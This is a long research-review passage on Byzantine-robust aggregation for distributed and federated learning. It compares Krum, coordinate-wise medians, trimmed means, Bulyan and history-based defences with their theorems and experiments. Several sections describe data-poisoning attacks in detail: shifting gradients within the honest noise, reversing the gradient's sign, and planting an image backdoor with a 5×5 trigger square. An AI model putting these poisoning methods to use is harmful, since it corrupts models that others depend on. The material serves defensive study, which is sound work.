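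- The Byzantine workers can change the proportion by at most δ.
- Chance differences among the honest workers change it by about 1/√n.
- The departure from a normal distribution changes it by at most 0.4748 · γ/√s, by a classical result called the Berry–Esseen theorem.

Here γ is the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³, for a single data point X with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Yin and colleagues call it the absolute skewness. Adding up the disturbances and multiplying by the standard deviation of a worker's average, 1/√s, gives an error of order

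δ/√s + 1/√(ns) + γ/s

The constant factor is about 4 when the disturbances sum to at most 1/3, and it grows without limit as the sum approaches 1/2.

The median requires only bounds on the variance and on γ, not light tails. However large an honest worker's error is, it counts as only one value on one side of the median.

Absolute skewness is a crude measure of asymmetry, since it is never less than 1. It is about 1.6 for normally distributed data, even though the median has no bias in that case. The term γ/s is therefore an upper bound on the error that skewness adds, and the actual error from skewness may be zero.

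Some of the constants are also very loose. In a linear regression example, Yin and colleagues prove that γ is at most 480. With that bound, their theorem would require more than 200,000 data points per worker to keep the disturbances below 1/2. A short calculation with fourth moments shows that γ is at most √3 in this example, so three data points per worker satisfy this part of the condition.

### How the rates compare

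The table compares the rates for δ = 0.1, without constants or factors of d. For the geometric median of means, it uses the rate as Yin and colleagues quote it, √δ/√s + 1/√(ns). The last row is the error of one honest worker that uses only its own data.

| Rate | n = 100, s = 10,000 | n = 1,000, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound and trimmed mean | 0.0020 | 0.042 |
| Median | 0.0021 | 0.142 |
| Geometric median of means | 0.0042 | 0.110 |
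| One honest worker alone | 0.0100 | 0.316 |

With 10,000 data points per worker, the median's extra term is only 0.0001, and the median and trimmed mean both have about half the error of the geometric median of means. Their advantage grows as attacks get smaller, because δ falls faster than √δ. At δ = 0.01, their Byzantine term is ten times smaller.

With ten data points per worker, the extra term is 0.1 and makes up most of the median's error. This happens in federated learning when many phones each hold little data. In the table, the median then has a worse error rate than the geometric median of means, but the omitted constants could reverse that order. In the exponential example, the actual bias was 0.033, a third of 1/s.

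Yin and colleagues state that the median is optimal when s is at least of order n. It is also optimal when s is at least 1/δ², since 1/s is then no larger than δ/√s. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, 100 data points per worker are enough for any number of workers.

Both rules do worse in high dimensions. The theorem for the median requires more workers than parameters, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the error of both rules exceeds the best possible error by a further factor of √d.

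Zhu and colleagues also object that the assumptions about skewness and tails are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. If one assumes only that the gradients have bounded covariance, their own lower bound contains √(δ/s) instead of δ/√s. The improvement from √δ to δ in the table therefore depends on the extra assumptions as well as the aggregation rules.

### Tests with wrong labels

Yin and colleagues tested their rules on MNIST, dividing the 60,000 training images at random among the workers. In the first two tests, the Byzantine workers replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9. They then followed the protocol, sending gradients computed from the altered labels. Yin and colleagues chose this attack because it produces moderate values, which are hard to detect.

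Yin and colleagues also tested an algorithm in which each worker communicates with the server only once. Each worker trains a complete model on its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models' parameters. In this test, the Byzantine worker trained on random labels. Feng and colleagues had proposed the same scheme with a geometric median, but proved only an error bound of order 1/√s. Yin and colleagues proved the same rate for their version as for gradient descent with the median, although only for quadratic losses.

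| Test accuracy | Workers (Byzantine) | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | – |

Logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss, lost 11 points of accuracy under averaging when 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Either robust rule recovered most of those points. On the convolutional network, the trimmed mean stayed 3.6 points below the result without an attack, and the median 6.9 points below. The one-round scheme also helped, although the theorem did not apply because the loss was not quadratic.

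The loss under averaging is larger than one might expect. All workers hold the same number of images, so averaging the gradients for logistic regression amounts to training on one dataset with 5% wrong labels, and the other 95% of the images of each digit are still labeled correctly. Yin and colleagues do not explain the size of the loss. Their gradient descent may also have stopped early, since the one-round scheme reached 91.8% without an attack, against 88.0% for gradient descent with the same type of model.

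They say these results support their view that the two rules are complementary, but the evidence is weak. Each worker held 1,500 images in one test and 6,000 in the other, so the 1/s term was small compared with the rest of the error. Neither test had many workers with little data, the case in which the theory predicts a clear disadvantage for the median. The attack was also far milder than the fault model allows, since the Byzantine workers did not adapt their gradients to those of the honest ones.

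### Corrupting different workers in different coordinates

About a week earlier, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) had proposed the coordinate-wise median in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* for a different reason. They were concerned with transmission faults, which may damage a few numbers in a gradient and leave the rest intact. The gradients that a server receives form a table with n rows, one per worker, and d columns, one per component. In the usual fault model, up to f whole rows may be false. Xie and colleagues allow up to f false entries in each column, and these can be in different rows for different columns, so every worker's gradient may contain some false numbers.

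Krum can fail when the false entries are spread across workers. Suppose that the first worker's first component is false, the second worker's second component is false, and so on. Every worker's vector then contains a false entry, even though each component is false for at most one worker. Krum outputs one of these vectors, so its output includes a false number that can be arbitrarily large. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs one of the vectors it receives can fail in this way.

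The geometric median also fails, as the earlier example with the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) shows. If the ones are false entries and grow to a million, the geometric median grows to a third of a million in every coordinate. The coordinate-wise median stays at (0, 0, 0) because it needs only a majority of correct values in each coordinate, whether or not the false values come from the same workers.

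Xie and colleagues also introduced "mean around median". In each coordinate, the server finds the median and averages the n − f values closest to it. With the five honest values of the earlier example and two Byzantine values of 10, the five values closest to the median are the honest ones, so the output is the honest mean of 1.03. A trimmed mean gives 1.18 because it drops as many low values as high ones.

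They measure resilience by Blanchard and colleagues' angle condition, extended to allow false entries in any row. With 20 workers and f = 6, the typical deviation of an honest gradient can be up to 27% of the true gradient's length for the median and 8% for the mean around the median. The original limit for Krum was 7%. These percentages depend heavily on the proofs, which replace the largest honest error with the sum of all honest errors. The mean around the median has a stricter limit than the median but did better in most of the experiments.

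In those experiments, 20 workers trained a small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and Xie and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs. One attack imitated memory or transmission errors by flipping four bits in one of the 20 values for each of the first 1,000 components. Training kept making progress only with the two coordinate-wise rules. With Krum and Multi-Krum, it got stuck at bad solutions for every value of f the researchers tried.

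Another attack targeted one of 20 servers that divided the parameters among them, multiplying each number arriving there by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. Again, only the coordinate-wise rules withstood the attack. The MNIST network has about 118,000 parameters, so this server handles about 5,900 of them. Each worker's message to it contains three false numbers on average, and about 95% of the messages contain at least one, although only one number in 2,000 is false. Coordinate-wise rules are also more practical in such systems because each server can process its own components without data from the others, whereas Krum needs distances between whole gradients.

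In a test with ordinary Byzantine workers, six of the 20 workers sent the negative sum of the correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median converged to bad solutions. The mean around the median performed as if there were no attack, and Krum reached the same accuracy more slowly.

The coordinate-wise median fails here even though most workers are honest. When six of the 20 values are huge and lie on one side, the median falls between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest values, counted from that side. For normally distributed noise, this is just over half a standard deviation from the honest mean. The shift occurs in every component, always against the honest gradient. With mini-batches of only 32 images, the noise in many components is probably larger than the gradient, so the median there has the wrong sign. In Yin and colleagues' analysis,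 this shift is the term δ/√s, which is small only if each worker computes its gradient from enough data.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless recommended the median for most applications, because it takes little computation, does not require knowing f, and fails only under an attack they considered hard to carry out in practice. But under their own fault model, attackers can know all the gradients.

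## What the three methods assumed and where the assumptions came from

Robust statistics supplied the median, the trimmed mean and the median of means, but many of the papers' assumptions came from other fields. The three groups defended some of their assumptions and listed others as open problems. The table compares Krum, the geometric median of means of Chen and colleagues, and the two coordinate-wise rules of Yin and colleagues.

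| Assumption | Krum | Geometric median of means | Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gradients | i.i.d. around the true gradient | Averages over i.i.d. data points | Averages over i.i.d. data points | Stochastic optimisation (Krum), statistical learning (the others) |
| Known f | Yes | Yes | Trimmed mean: an upper bound. Median: no | Fault tolerance and robust statistics |
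| Honest majority | n > 2f + 2 | n ≥ 2(1 + ε)f | δ below 1/2 by some margin | Fault tolerance and robust statistics |
| Data | Fresh sample every round | Fixed and reused | Fixed and reused | Stochastic optimisation (Krum), statistical learning (the others) |
| Noise and tails | Small noise relative to the true gradient, bounded moments up to the fourth | Light tails | Trimmed mean: light tails. Median: bounded variance and skewness | Stochastic optimisation (Krum's moments), probability theory (light tails) |
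| Server | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | Practice in distributed training |
| Rounds | Synchronous | Synchronous | Synchronous | Practice in distributed training, fault tolerance |

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (the Krum group) cited no work on robust statistics in their March 2017 paper or in *Brief Announcement*, the short version from that July. Of the short version's twelve references, four are on distributed computing and five on stochastic optimisation. The other three are a machine-learning system, a newspaper article and the full version of the paper. The short version does describe part of the proof as reminiscent of "the geometric median technique", so the group may have known more of the statistical literature than it cited.

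The other two groups knew that literature well. Chen and colleagues cite four works on the geometric median and another, by Hendrik Lopuhaä and Peter Rousseeuw, for its breakdown point. Yin and colleagues cite Huber but explain that they could not simply use his M-estimators, the family that includes his compromise between the mean and the median. Those estimators need access to all the data, and in distributed training each message can carry only about d numbers.

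### Identically distributed data

Blanchard and colleagues say that honest gradients will be i.i.d. if every data sample is drawn uniformly and independently, "as classically assumed in the literature of machine learning". They cite a 1998 paper by Léon Bottou on online learning, so the assumption came from stochastic optimisation. It is also partly an instruction to whoever runs the system to sample the data this way.

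In a data centre, the operator can follow that instruction by having all the workers draw their mini-batches at random, with replacement, from one shared dataset. The gradients are then i.i.d. by construction, and fresh samples never run out. But they estimate the gradient of the average loss on that dataset, so training looks for the parameters that fit the dataset best, without establishing how well those parameters do on new data.

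This may explain why the other two groups describe the Krum setting differently. Chen and colleagues say that all workers share a fixed dataset and minimise the average loss on it, while Yin and colleagues say that the workers have unlimited access to independent random gradients. Both descriptions fit random sampling from a shared dataset.

In federated learning, which motivated both of these groups, the data stay on people's phones and no operator can shuffle them, so whether the data are i.i.d. depends on the phones' owners. Chen and colleagues assume i.i.d. data as part of "a standard statistical learning setup" and do not defend the assumption further. They leave "unevenly distributed training data" to future work, but they seem to mean uneven amounts, because they describe giving each worker the same number of data points as a simplification and say that the results extend to numbers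 of the same order. They do not discuss whether one owner's data might differ in kind from another's.

Yin and colleagues do not discuss this assumption either, and their experiments could not have revealed a problem with it, because the images were divided among the workers at random. The three reviewers whose comments NIPS published with *Machine Learning with Adversaries* raised many objections, but none asked whether honest workers would have similar data. Of the assumptions in the table, this one came closest to going unexamined, although it did not originate in robust statistics in particular.

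Reusing the data was a more deliberate choice. Chen and colleagues wanted few rounds of communication because phones have slow and unreliable connections. They cite a report from Google as showing that stochastic gradient descent needs 10 to 100 times as much communication as standard gradient descent, which uses all the local data in every round.

### Biased data as a fault

The Krum group considered workers with unusual data but classified them as faulty. The abstract of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* lists "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, along with software bugs, network asynchrony and attackers. The July announcement also mentions biases in how the data samples are distributed.

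The model requires an honest worker's gradient to have the true gradient as its expected value. A worker that follows the protocol on unrepresentative data does not meet this condition, so the theorem covers it only as one of the f Byzantine workers. This is sensible in a data centre. If the operator meant to shuffle the data and one worker received only photographs of cats, something went wrong, and the server loses little by ignoring that worker.

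Assuming that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution is much less sensible when the data belong to the workers. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together, and 12 of them treat unusual groups of patients. Then f, the number of workers counted as Byzantine, must be at least 12, and no method that needs an honest majority offers a guarantee. Even if only three hospitals are unusual, a rule that ignores them satisfies the theorem, but the model may work badly for their patients.

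All three methods treat delay in a similar way. In the synchronous model of Chen and colleagues, a worker whose message does not arrive "must be Byzantine", so a phone that has lost its connection counts as one of the f Byzantine workers allowed for. Research on fault tolerance has always counted silent machines this way. That does little harm there because a crashed processor has no information to contribute, but in distributed learning a worker with unusual data may have information that no other worker has.

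### The number of Byzantine workers

Assuming a known f was standard in both Byzantine fault tolerance and robust statistics. The algorithms for approximate agreement and clock synchronisation discard the f highest and f lowest values, and a statistician who computes a trimmed mean has to choose how many values to trim. Krum uses f to set the number of neighbours it counts, and Chen and colleagues use it to choose the number of batches.

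Their justification is that f "can be estimated from the existing system failures statistics". This is reasonable for accidental faults, as long as the server sets f some margin above the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 phones fails independently in 1% of rounds. An average of ten phones then fail per round, but f = 10 would be too low in about 42% of rounds. With f = 25, the chance that failures exceed f even once in 1,000 rounds is less than 2%.

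For attacks, the justification is weak. Chen and colleagues argue for Byzantine tolerance partly because outsiders can easily reprogram phones and take complete control of them. An attacker who can do this to ten phones may be able to do it to 300, and past crash records don't show whether that is possible. The records would help only if they reflected some limit on the attacker's resources.

The NIPS reviewer who asked how the server would know f called averaging n − f gradients in Multi-Krum a "strongly omniscient choice". The objection applies equally to plain Krum, whose score also depends on f. Another reviewer acknowledged that testing with 33% Byzantine workers was standard in distributed computing, but did not think this made the rate realistic for machine learning. The figure probably comes from the old requirement that n ≥ 3f + 1, which does not apply to a system with a trusted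 server.

Yin and colleagues dealt most openly with the assumption that the Byzantine fraction is known. In comparing their two rules, they state that the trimmed mean requires this knowledge and the median does not, and they warn that a loose upper bound may make the trimmed mean's error larger. However, in their logistic regression test they set the trimming level to 5%, exactly the fraction of Byzantine workers, so the test does not measure the effect of a wrong guess.

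The median can be computed without knowing f, but its guarantee holds only if f is small enough. Any rule that must produce a single answer needs an honest majority, as the example with half the gradients near 0 and half near 10 showed. Work in robust statistics had already begun to look beyond this limit, and Yin and colleagues cite a 2017 example by Moses Charikar and others on datasets in which most points are adversarial. Such methods return a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is good, or use a small amount of trusted data to choose between them. Yin and colleagues thought these methods could not be directly applied to distributed learning with general loss functions.

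### Noise and light tails

Statisticians had used the median of means to avoid assuming light tails, so that assumption did not come with the method. Chen and colleagues call their technical assumptions "rather standard" and refer to Roman Vershynin's lecture notes on random matrices. They add that weaker assumptions might be enough for looser bounds.

Krum's theorem permits heavier tails. For the tails, Blanchard and colleagues require only that the second, third and fourth moments of a gradient's length are bounded by an expression that may grow with the size of the parameters. This assumption again comes from Bottou, who used it to control the effect of finite step size. They also require the noise to be small compared with the true gradient. This condition is far more restrictive, and they give no precedent for it because it comes from their own proof.

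To defend their assumptions, Yin and colleagues say that the variance and skewness of the gradients are small in many learning problems, and derive bounds for linear regression as examples. The bounds are not small, since the skewness bound is 480, or 429 with normally distributed features, and the variance bound grows in proportion to d. The examples show that the assumptions can hold, but give little idea of how well the assumptions describe a neural network.

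### The server and the rounds

Researchers in fault tolerance would normally object to a server whose failure stops the whole system. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest state machine replication, the technique they had rejected for the workers. It suits the server better because the aggregation rule is deterministic, so copies that receive the same gradients should compute the same result, and a vote can expose a faulty copy. But a Byzantine worker could then send different gradients to different copies, and the copies would first have to solve the Byzantine generals problem to agree on what each worker had sent.

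Chen and colleagues also note in a footnote that practical systems use several servers because one lacks the bandwidth to handle all the messages, and they say their method works in that case too. They do not consider Byzantine faults in the servers. They are more open about the limits of synchronous rounds, noting that one slow phone can delay a whole round, and they leave asynchronous training to future work. Yin and colleagues mention stalled computation as a cause of failure but do not discuss what the server should do about slow workers.

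### From random contamination to an adaptive attacker

In robust statistics, Huber's model assumes random contamination that affects a single estimate. The largest change in Byzantine learning is that Byzantine workers can respond to the honest values in every round.

In one respect, the Byzantine model makes the server's task easier, because it strictly limits the number of bad values. If instead each of 20 workers is bad with probability 30%, six are bad on average, but there is a 39% chance of seven or more and a 4.8% chance of ten or more. That risk might be acceptable for a single estimate, but if the bad workers were redrawn at random in each of 1,000 rounds, the honest workers would lack a majority in about 48 of them. With 1,000 workers instead of 20, this would practically never happen.

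An attacker who knows the honest values can attack more effectively. In the earlier example with seven workers, if the true gradient is 1, two bad workers can move the median to 1.15 by sending very high values, or to 0.9 by sending very low ones. An attacker who has not seen the honest values cannot tell which does more damage.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the attackers also know the server's random choices. This rules out averaging a random subset of the gradients, because a Byzantine worker would know when it was in the subset and which honest values to cancel. Chen and colleagues suggest that random selection might work if the choices were secret. This seems doubtful, because if one of 20 workers is Byzantine and the server averages five at random, that worker is included in a quarter of the rounds, and a single enormous vector is enough to ruin the parameters. Their other suggestion,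 averaging the shortest gradients, is more promising. If the server keeps the n − f shortest, none of them can be longer than the longest honest gradient.

Repetition matters because small errors in a constant direction do not cancel. For example, a model might have one parameter w, the loss w²/2 and a step size of 0.01, with an aggregated gradient that is wrong by 0.1 in every round. If the sign of the error is random each time, w typically ends up about 0.007 from the minimum, but if the sign is always the same, w settles 0.1 away, about 14 times as far. Huber's model can also produce a constant error, since its contaminating distribution H may be one-sided. But H is fixed in advance, whereas Byzantine workers can change the direction of the error as the parameters move.

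Chen and colleagues also let the attacker control a different set of f workers in each round, but not alter the data stored on them. If the attacker could permanently corrupt the data of f new workers per round, it would eventually control most of the datasets. With 60 workers and f = 2, it would control half of them after 15 rounds. The method does tolerate corrupted data if it affects at most f workers in total over the whole of training.

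### Which guarantees survived

The change did not affect guarantees that hold for any list of values. The breakdown point already allows for the worst possible replacement values. The lemma on the geometric median and the bound on the trimmed mean require enough accurate honest values and place no condition on the other values. These results hold whether or not the bad values are accidental, their senders saw the honest values first, or the same workers send them in the next round.

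Chen and colleagues built their proof on the assumption that the attacker cannot change the stored data. The first part is deterministic and shows that training converges, whatever the Byzantine workers send, if the stored data give accurate gradients in enough batches. The second part calculates the probability that the data are this good. It covers the data on all the workers, including those that later send false gradients. The attacker cannot affect this probability because it depends only on the stored data.

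Guarantees that relied on independence needed new proofs. For reused data, Chen et al. and Yin et al. derived bounds that hold over all parameter settings. Yin et al. also had to extend Minsker and Strawn's analysis of the median, which dealt mainly with one-time estimates.

Blanchard and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming fresh data in each round, so that a guarantee for one round applies to every round. They still needed a new proof because both Krum and their angle criterion were new.

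Lower bounds carry over more easily, because an attacker with full knowledge can always imitate random contamination. The only obstacle is the number of bad workers, which can exceed δn in the lower bound of Yin and colleagues because each worker is Byzantine with probability δ. They say this makes the analysis slightly easier and believe the result extends to a fixed number of Byzantine workers.

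A short calculation supports them. If each of 100 workers is Byzantine with probability 5% instead of 10%, the number of Byzantine workers exceeds the limit of ten only about 1% of the time. An algorithm that could beat the resulting lower bound against any ten attackers would therefore also beat it against random ones in nearly every case, which is impossible. Halving the probability halves the part of the bound due to Byzantine workers but doesn't change the bound's order.

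## Attacks that stay within the spread of honest gradients

The theorems of 2017 and 2018 bound how far the server's output can be from the true gradient in one round. Training can fail even within that bound, because the bound grows with the noise in the honest gradients, and late in training the noise is often larger than the gradient itself. In 2018 and 2019, three groups designed attacks that exploit this weakness by having Byzantine workers send vectors about as close to the honest gradients as the honest gradients are to each other.

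### A median with the wrong sign

Suppose that many workers train a model with one parameter. The honest gradients follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and 20% of the workers are Byzantine and send very low values. Half of all the values lie below the median. The Byzantine workers supply 20 percentage points of that half, so honest workers supply the other 30, which is 37.5% of the honest workers. The median is therefore the 37.5th percentile of the honest distribution, about 0.32 standard deviations below its mean:

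0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22

The server raises the parameter when it should lower it, because the true gradient is positive. If the true gradient were 1, the same attack would give a median of 0.68, and the server would move the parameter in the right direction but not far enough.

The false values do not have to be extreme. Any value below −0.22 moves the median just as far, and a value of −0.5 would not look suspicious, because 27% of the honest gradients are lower.

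The shift has the same direction in every round, so it does not cancel out, and it causes a larger error when the loss is flatter. For the loss μw²/2, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves, the server's output is about μw − 0.32, so w settles at about 0.32/μ instead of 0. The error is about 0.32 for μ = 1 and 32 for μ = 0.01.

### One component out of a million

The first of the three attacks concentrates all the damage in one parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, two of whom had worked on Krum, described it in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Krum and the geometric median rely on distances between vectors, which in high dimensions are mostly noise.

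If the noise is independent in each of the d components and has standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2dσ². A Byzantine worker could send the mean of the honest gradients with a number γ added to one component. This vector's squared distance from an honest gradient is about dσ² + γ², which is less than 2dσ² when γ is below √d · σ. Krum therefore selects this vector over the honest ones. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can shift one component of the gradient by almost 1,000 standard deviations per round.

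The geometric median is also vulnerable to this attack. If 20% of the workers pull it along one component, it moves about 0.26 · √d · σ before the honest workers' pull balances theirs. For a million parameters, that is 258 standard deviations. The coordinate-wise median would move only 0.32 standard deviations in that component.

The attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues can work even when every condition of Krum's theorem holds, and they did not dispute the convergence proofs. The theorem allows an error of order √d · σ, and an attacker can put all of it into one component. The theorem guarantees only that the true gradient tends to zero, but a non-convex loss can have many points with zero gradient, and the model may be useless at some of them. The researchers tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of about 80,000 and one million parameters, and found it highly effective against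 the existing rules.

Their remedy, Bulyan, works in two steps and needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers:

- The server runs Krum, sets the selected vector aside and repeats this on the rest until it has n − 2f vectors.
- In each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values that are closest to their median.

With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, Bulyan's first step selects 27 vectors and its second averages three values per coordinate. At most 12 of the 27 can be Byzantine, so honest values surround the median in every coordinate. This reduces how far an attacker can shift a single component from order √d · σ to order σ. In experiments, training with Bulyan converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, although the workers needed larger mini-batches.

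*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the same condition on noise for Bulyan as for Krum, with the same factor η. For 51 workers and f = 12, η is about 23.5, so an honest gradient's typical deviation from the true gradient can be at most 4.3% of the true gradient's length.

### One standard deviation in every component

An attacker can also spread the error evenly across the gradient's d components. Adding σ to every component changes the gradient by the same squared distance, dσ², as adding √d · σ to one component, but no single component looks unusual when the error is spread.

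Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built their attack this way. They argued that all earlier defences relied on the assumption that an attacker has to make large changes to do harm. Their Byzantine workers estimate the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of each component j and all send

μⱼ + z · σⱼ

for the same small number z. They do not need to see the honest workers' messages. Because the data are i.i.d., they can estimate both quantities from their own data. The workers in this design train locally for a while and send new parameters instead of gradients, but the server faces the same aggregation problem.

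Baruch and colleagues choose z by working out how many honest workers the attackers need for a majority. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attackers need two honest workers whose values are even further from the mean than their own. Since 48/50 = 0.96, Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.75, the point that 96% of a normal distribution lies below. They expect enough honest workers to lie beyond this point "with high probability". But only 26 workers are honest, and the chance that at least two of them exceed 1.75 standard deviations is about 28%. The value of z also depends strongly on the number of attackers. For 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, the formula gives only about 0.6, yet the experiments used up to 1.5. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

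Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift does harm by shifting the parameters of all the workers under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and one standard deviation lowered it to 20.9%. On MNIST, one standard deviation lowered accuracy less, from 96.1% to 82.4%. The workers' parameters vary less on this easier task, so the same number of standard deviations gives a smaller shift.

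They then attacked CIFAR-10 training with 20% of 51 workers and z = 1. They report the drops in accuracy as percentages, which must be relative to the 59.6% accuracy reached without an attack, because Krum's drop is larger than 59.6%. The trimmed mean in this test averages the n − 2f values closest to the median.

| Aggregation rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% |
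| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The undefended average did best against this attack. It counts the false values in proportion to their number, so the attack moves it by 0.2 standard deviations. A median would move by 0.32, because it ignores how far away the honest values on the other side are. Krum can select a Byzantine vector as its output, which then moves by the full shift, and its accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Bulyan does poorly because its first step discards so many honest vectors. But the server could not safely go back to averaging, because a single worker can control an average.

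With even smaller changes, the attackers could plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The pattern was a bright square of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner, and the attackers controlled 12 of the 51 workers, whose gradients stayed within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On MNIST, the backdoor worked for at least 99.9% of the images with the square under all three robust rules, compared with 36.9% under averaging. The models trained with the robust rules still classified about 95% of normal images correctly, so their accuracy would have given little sign of the attack.

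The noise limit for Krum and Bulyan is not met, because mini-batches of ordinary size do not give gradients accurate to within 4%. Yin and colleagues' theorem on the trimmed mean has no such limit, but it assumes that each worker uses all its local data in every round. The workers in the MNIST test used mini-batches of 83 images out of about 1,180, which made the noise nearly four times as large as with full local gradients. Even where the theorem holds, it permits an error of order δ/√s, and for neural networks it guarantees only that the true gradient becomes about that small at some point.

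### Reversing the direction

A month later, the group that had recommended the coordinate-wise median for most applications published an attack on it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that a bound on distance is not enough near a minimum. When the true gradient g is close to zero, a vector can be close to g and still point the opposite way. They proposed that a rule should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if

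⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0

where F is the server's output. Otherwise the loss increases on average, even with small steps.

Their example for the median has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. For Krum, they use six honest gradients, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers that all send −0.1. Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and outputs the one with the lowest score. The nearest neighbours of a Byzantine gradient are the other two Byzantine gradients and the honest gradients 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the gradient 0, so Krum outputs −0.1.

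The median and Krum need different attacks. Against the median, the Byzantine workers send values beyond all the honest ones, at any distance, on the side opposite to the true gradient. If the true gradient is positive and just under half the workers are Byzantine, the median is then the lowest honest value. Xie and colleagues prove that this value is on average at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the true gradient. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, that bound is 0.29σ, and for normal noise the actual average gap is about 1.67σ. Against Krum, the Byzantine workers send a small negative multiple of the honest mean, because Krum would reject a large one.

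Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and mini-batches of 50 images, and averaged the results over ten runs. They started each attack after training had made some progress. The Byzantine workers all sent the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by −ε.

| Rule | Byzantine workers | Training fails | Training succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | ε = 0.1 and ε = 10; at ε = 0 it stops making progress | ε = −10 |
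| Krum | 11 | ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | ε = 10 |

These results explain why the original experiments did not expose the problem. Blanchard and colleagues' attackers sent a large negative multiple of the gradient, which corresponds to the last column for Krum. Yin and colleagues' attackers used wrong labels, which probably put false values on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancelled.

The proposed criterion is closer to earlier work than Xie and colleagues suggest, because Blanchard and colleagues' angle condition already requires a positive scalar product between the gradient g and the expected output. If Krum's output points the wrong way on average, the theorem's noise condition must have failed. With 11 of 25 workers Byzantine, the most that Krum allows, the original analysis requires a typical deviation below 1.7% of the gradient's length, while the 2026 bound of Bareilles and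 colleagues allows up to about 20%.

The theorem for the median does not apply here, for a different reason. Yin and colleagues require the Byzantine fraction, the chance differences among honest workers and the effect of skewness to add up to less than 1/2. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, the fraction alone is 48%, and chance differences of order 1/√25 take the sum well past the limit. The attack therefore tests the median in an extreme case. However, in the opening example, a Byzantine fraction of only 20% reverses the sign of the estimate once the gradient is small compared with the noise. The theorem still holds in that case, but its error bound is larger than the gradient.

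### Comparing workers over many rounds

All the rules described so far treat each round separately. A shift of one standard deviation is unremarkable in a single round, but an honest worker would not make the same error in a hundred consecutive rounds.

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) used this idea before the 2019 attacks. Every worker computes one gradient on fresh data per round, and the server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients. After k rounds, chance differences between the honest workers' averages have shrunk to order 1/√k. The server permanently removes any worker whose average is too far from the others. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the honest averages typically deviate by 0.1 after 100 rounds, while the average of a worker that always adds 1 is still off by about 1.

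An attacker could pass this test with errors that cancel in the average but do harm at particular moments. Alistarh and colleagues therefore add a second test. In each round, the server takes the scalar product of each worker's gradient with the parameters' displacement from their starting point, and it compares the running averages of these products across workers. Byzantine workers that pass both tests can remain, but they provably do negligible damage.

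For a convex and smooth loss, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the lowest loss is, up to constants and logarithms,

T ≈ 1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε²

For ε = 0.01, 100 workers and δ = 0.1, each term equals 100, so the Byzantine workers increase the number of rounds from 200 to 300. Alistarh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the last term. Solving the last two terms for the error gives an error of order δ/√T + 1/√(nT). Yin and colleagues found the same rate with s, the number of data points per worker, in place of T. A server that keeps information from past rounds can thus treat T small samples as one large sample, and its error keeps shrinking during training.

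The method makes stricter assumptions than later methods. The loss must be convex, which excludes neural networks, and the noise must never exceed a fixed bound, which excludes even normally distributed noise. A 2021 extension by Allen-Zhu and others covers non-convex losses but keeps the bound on noise.

### Why one round is not enough

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that memory is necessary. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same if someone reshuffles the workers' names in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median are all of this type. If the noise has variance σ² and the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, there are problems for which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

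δσ²/μ

however many rounds the training lasts.

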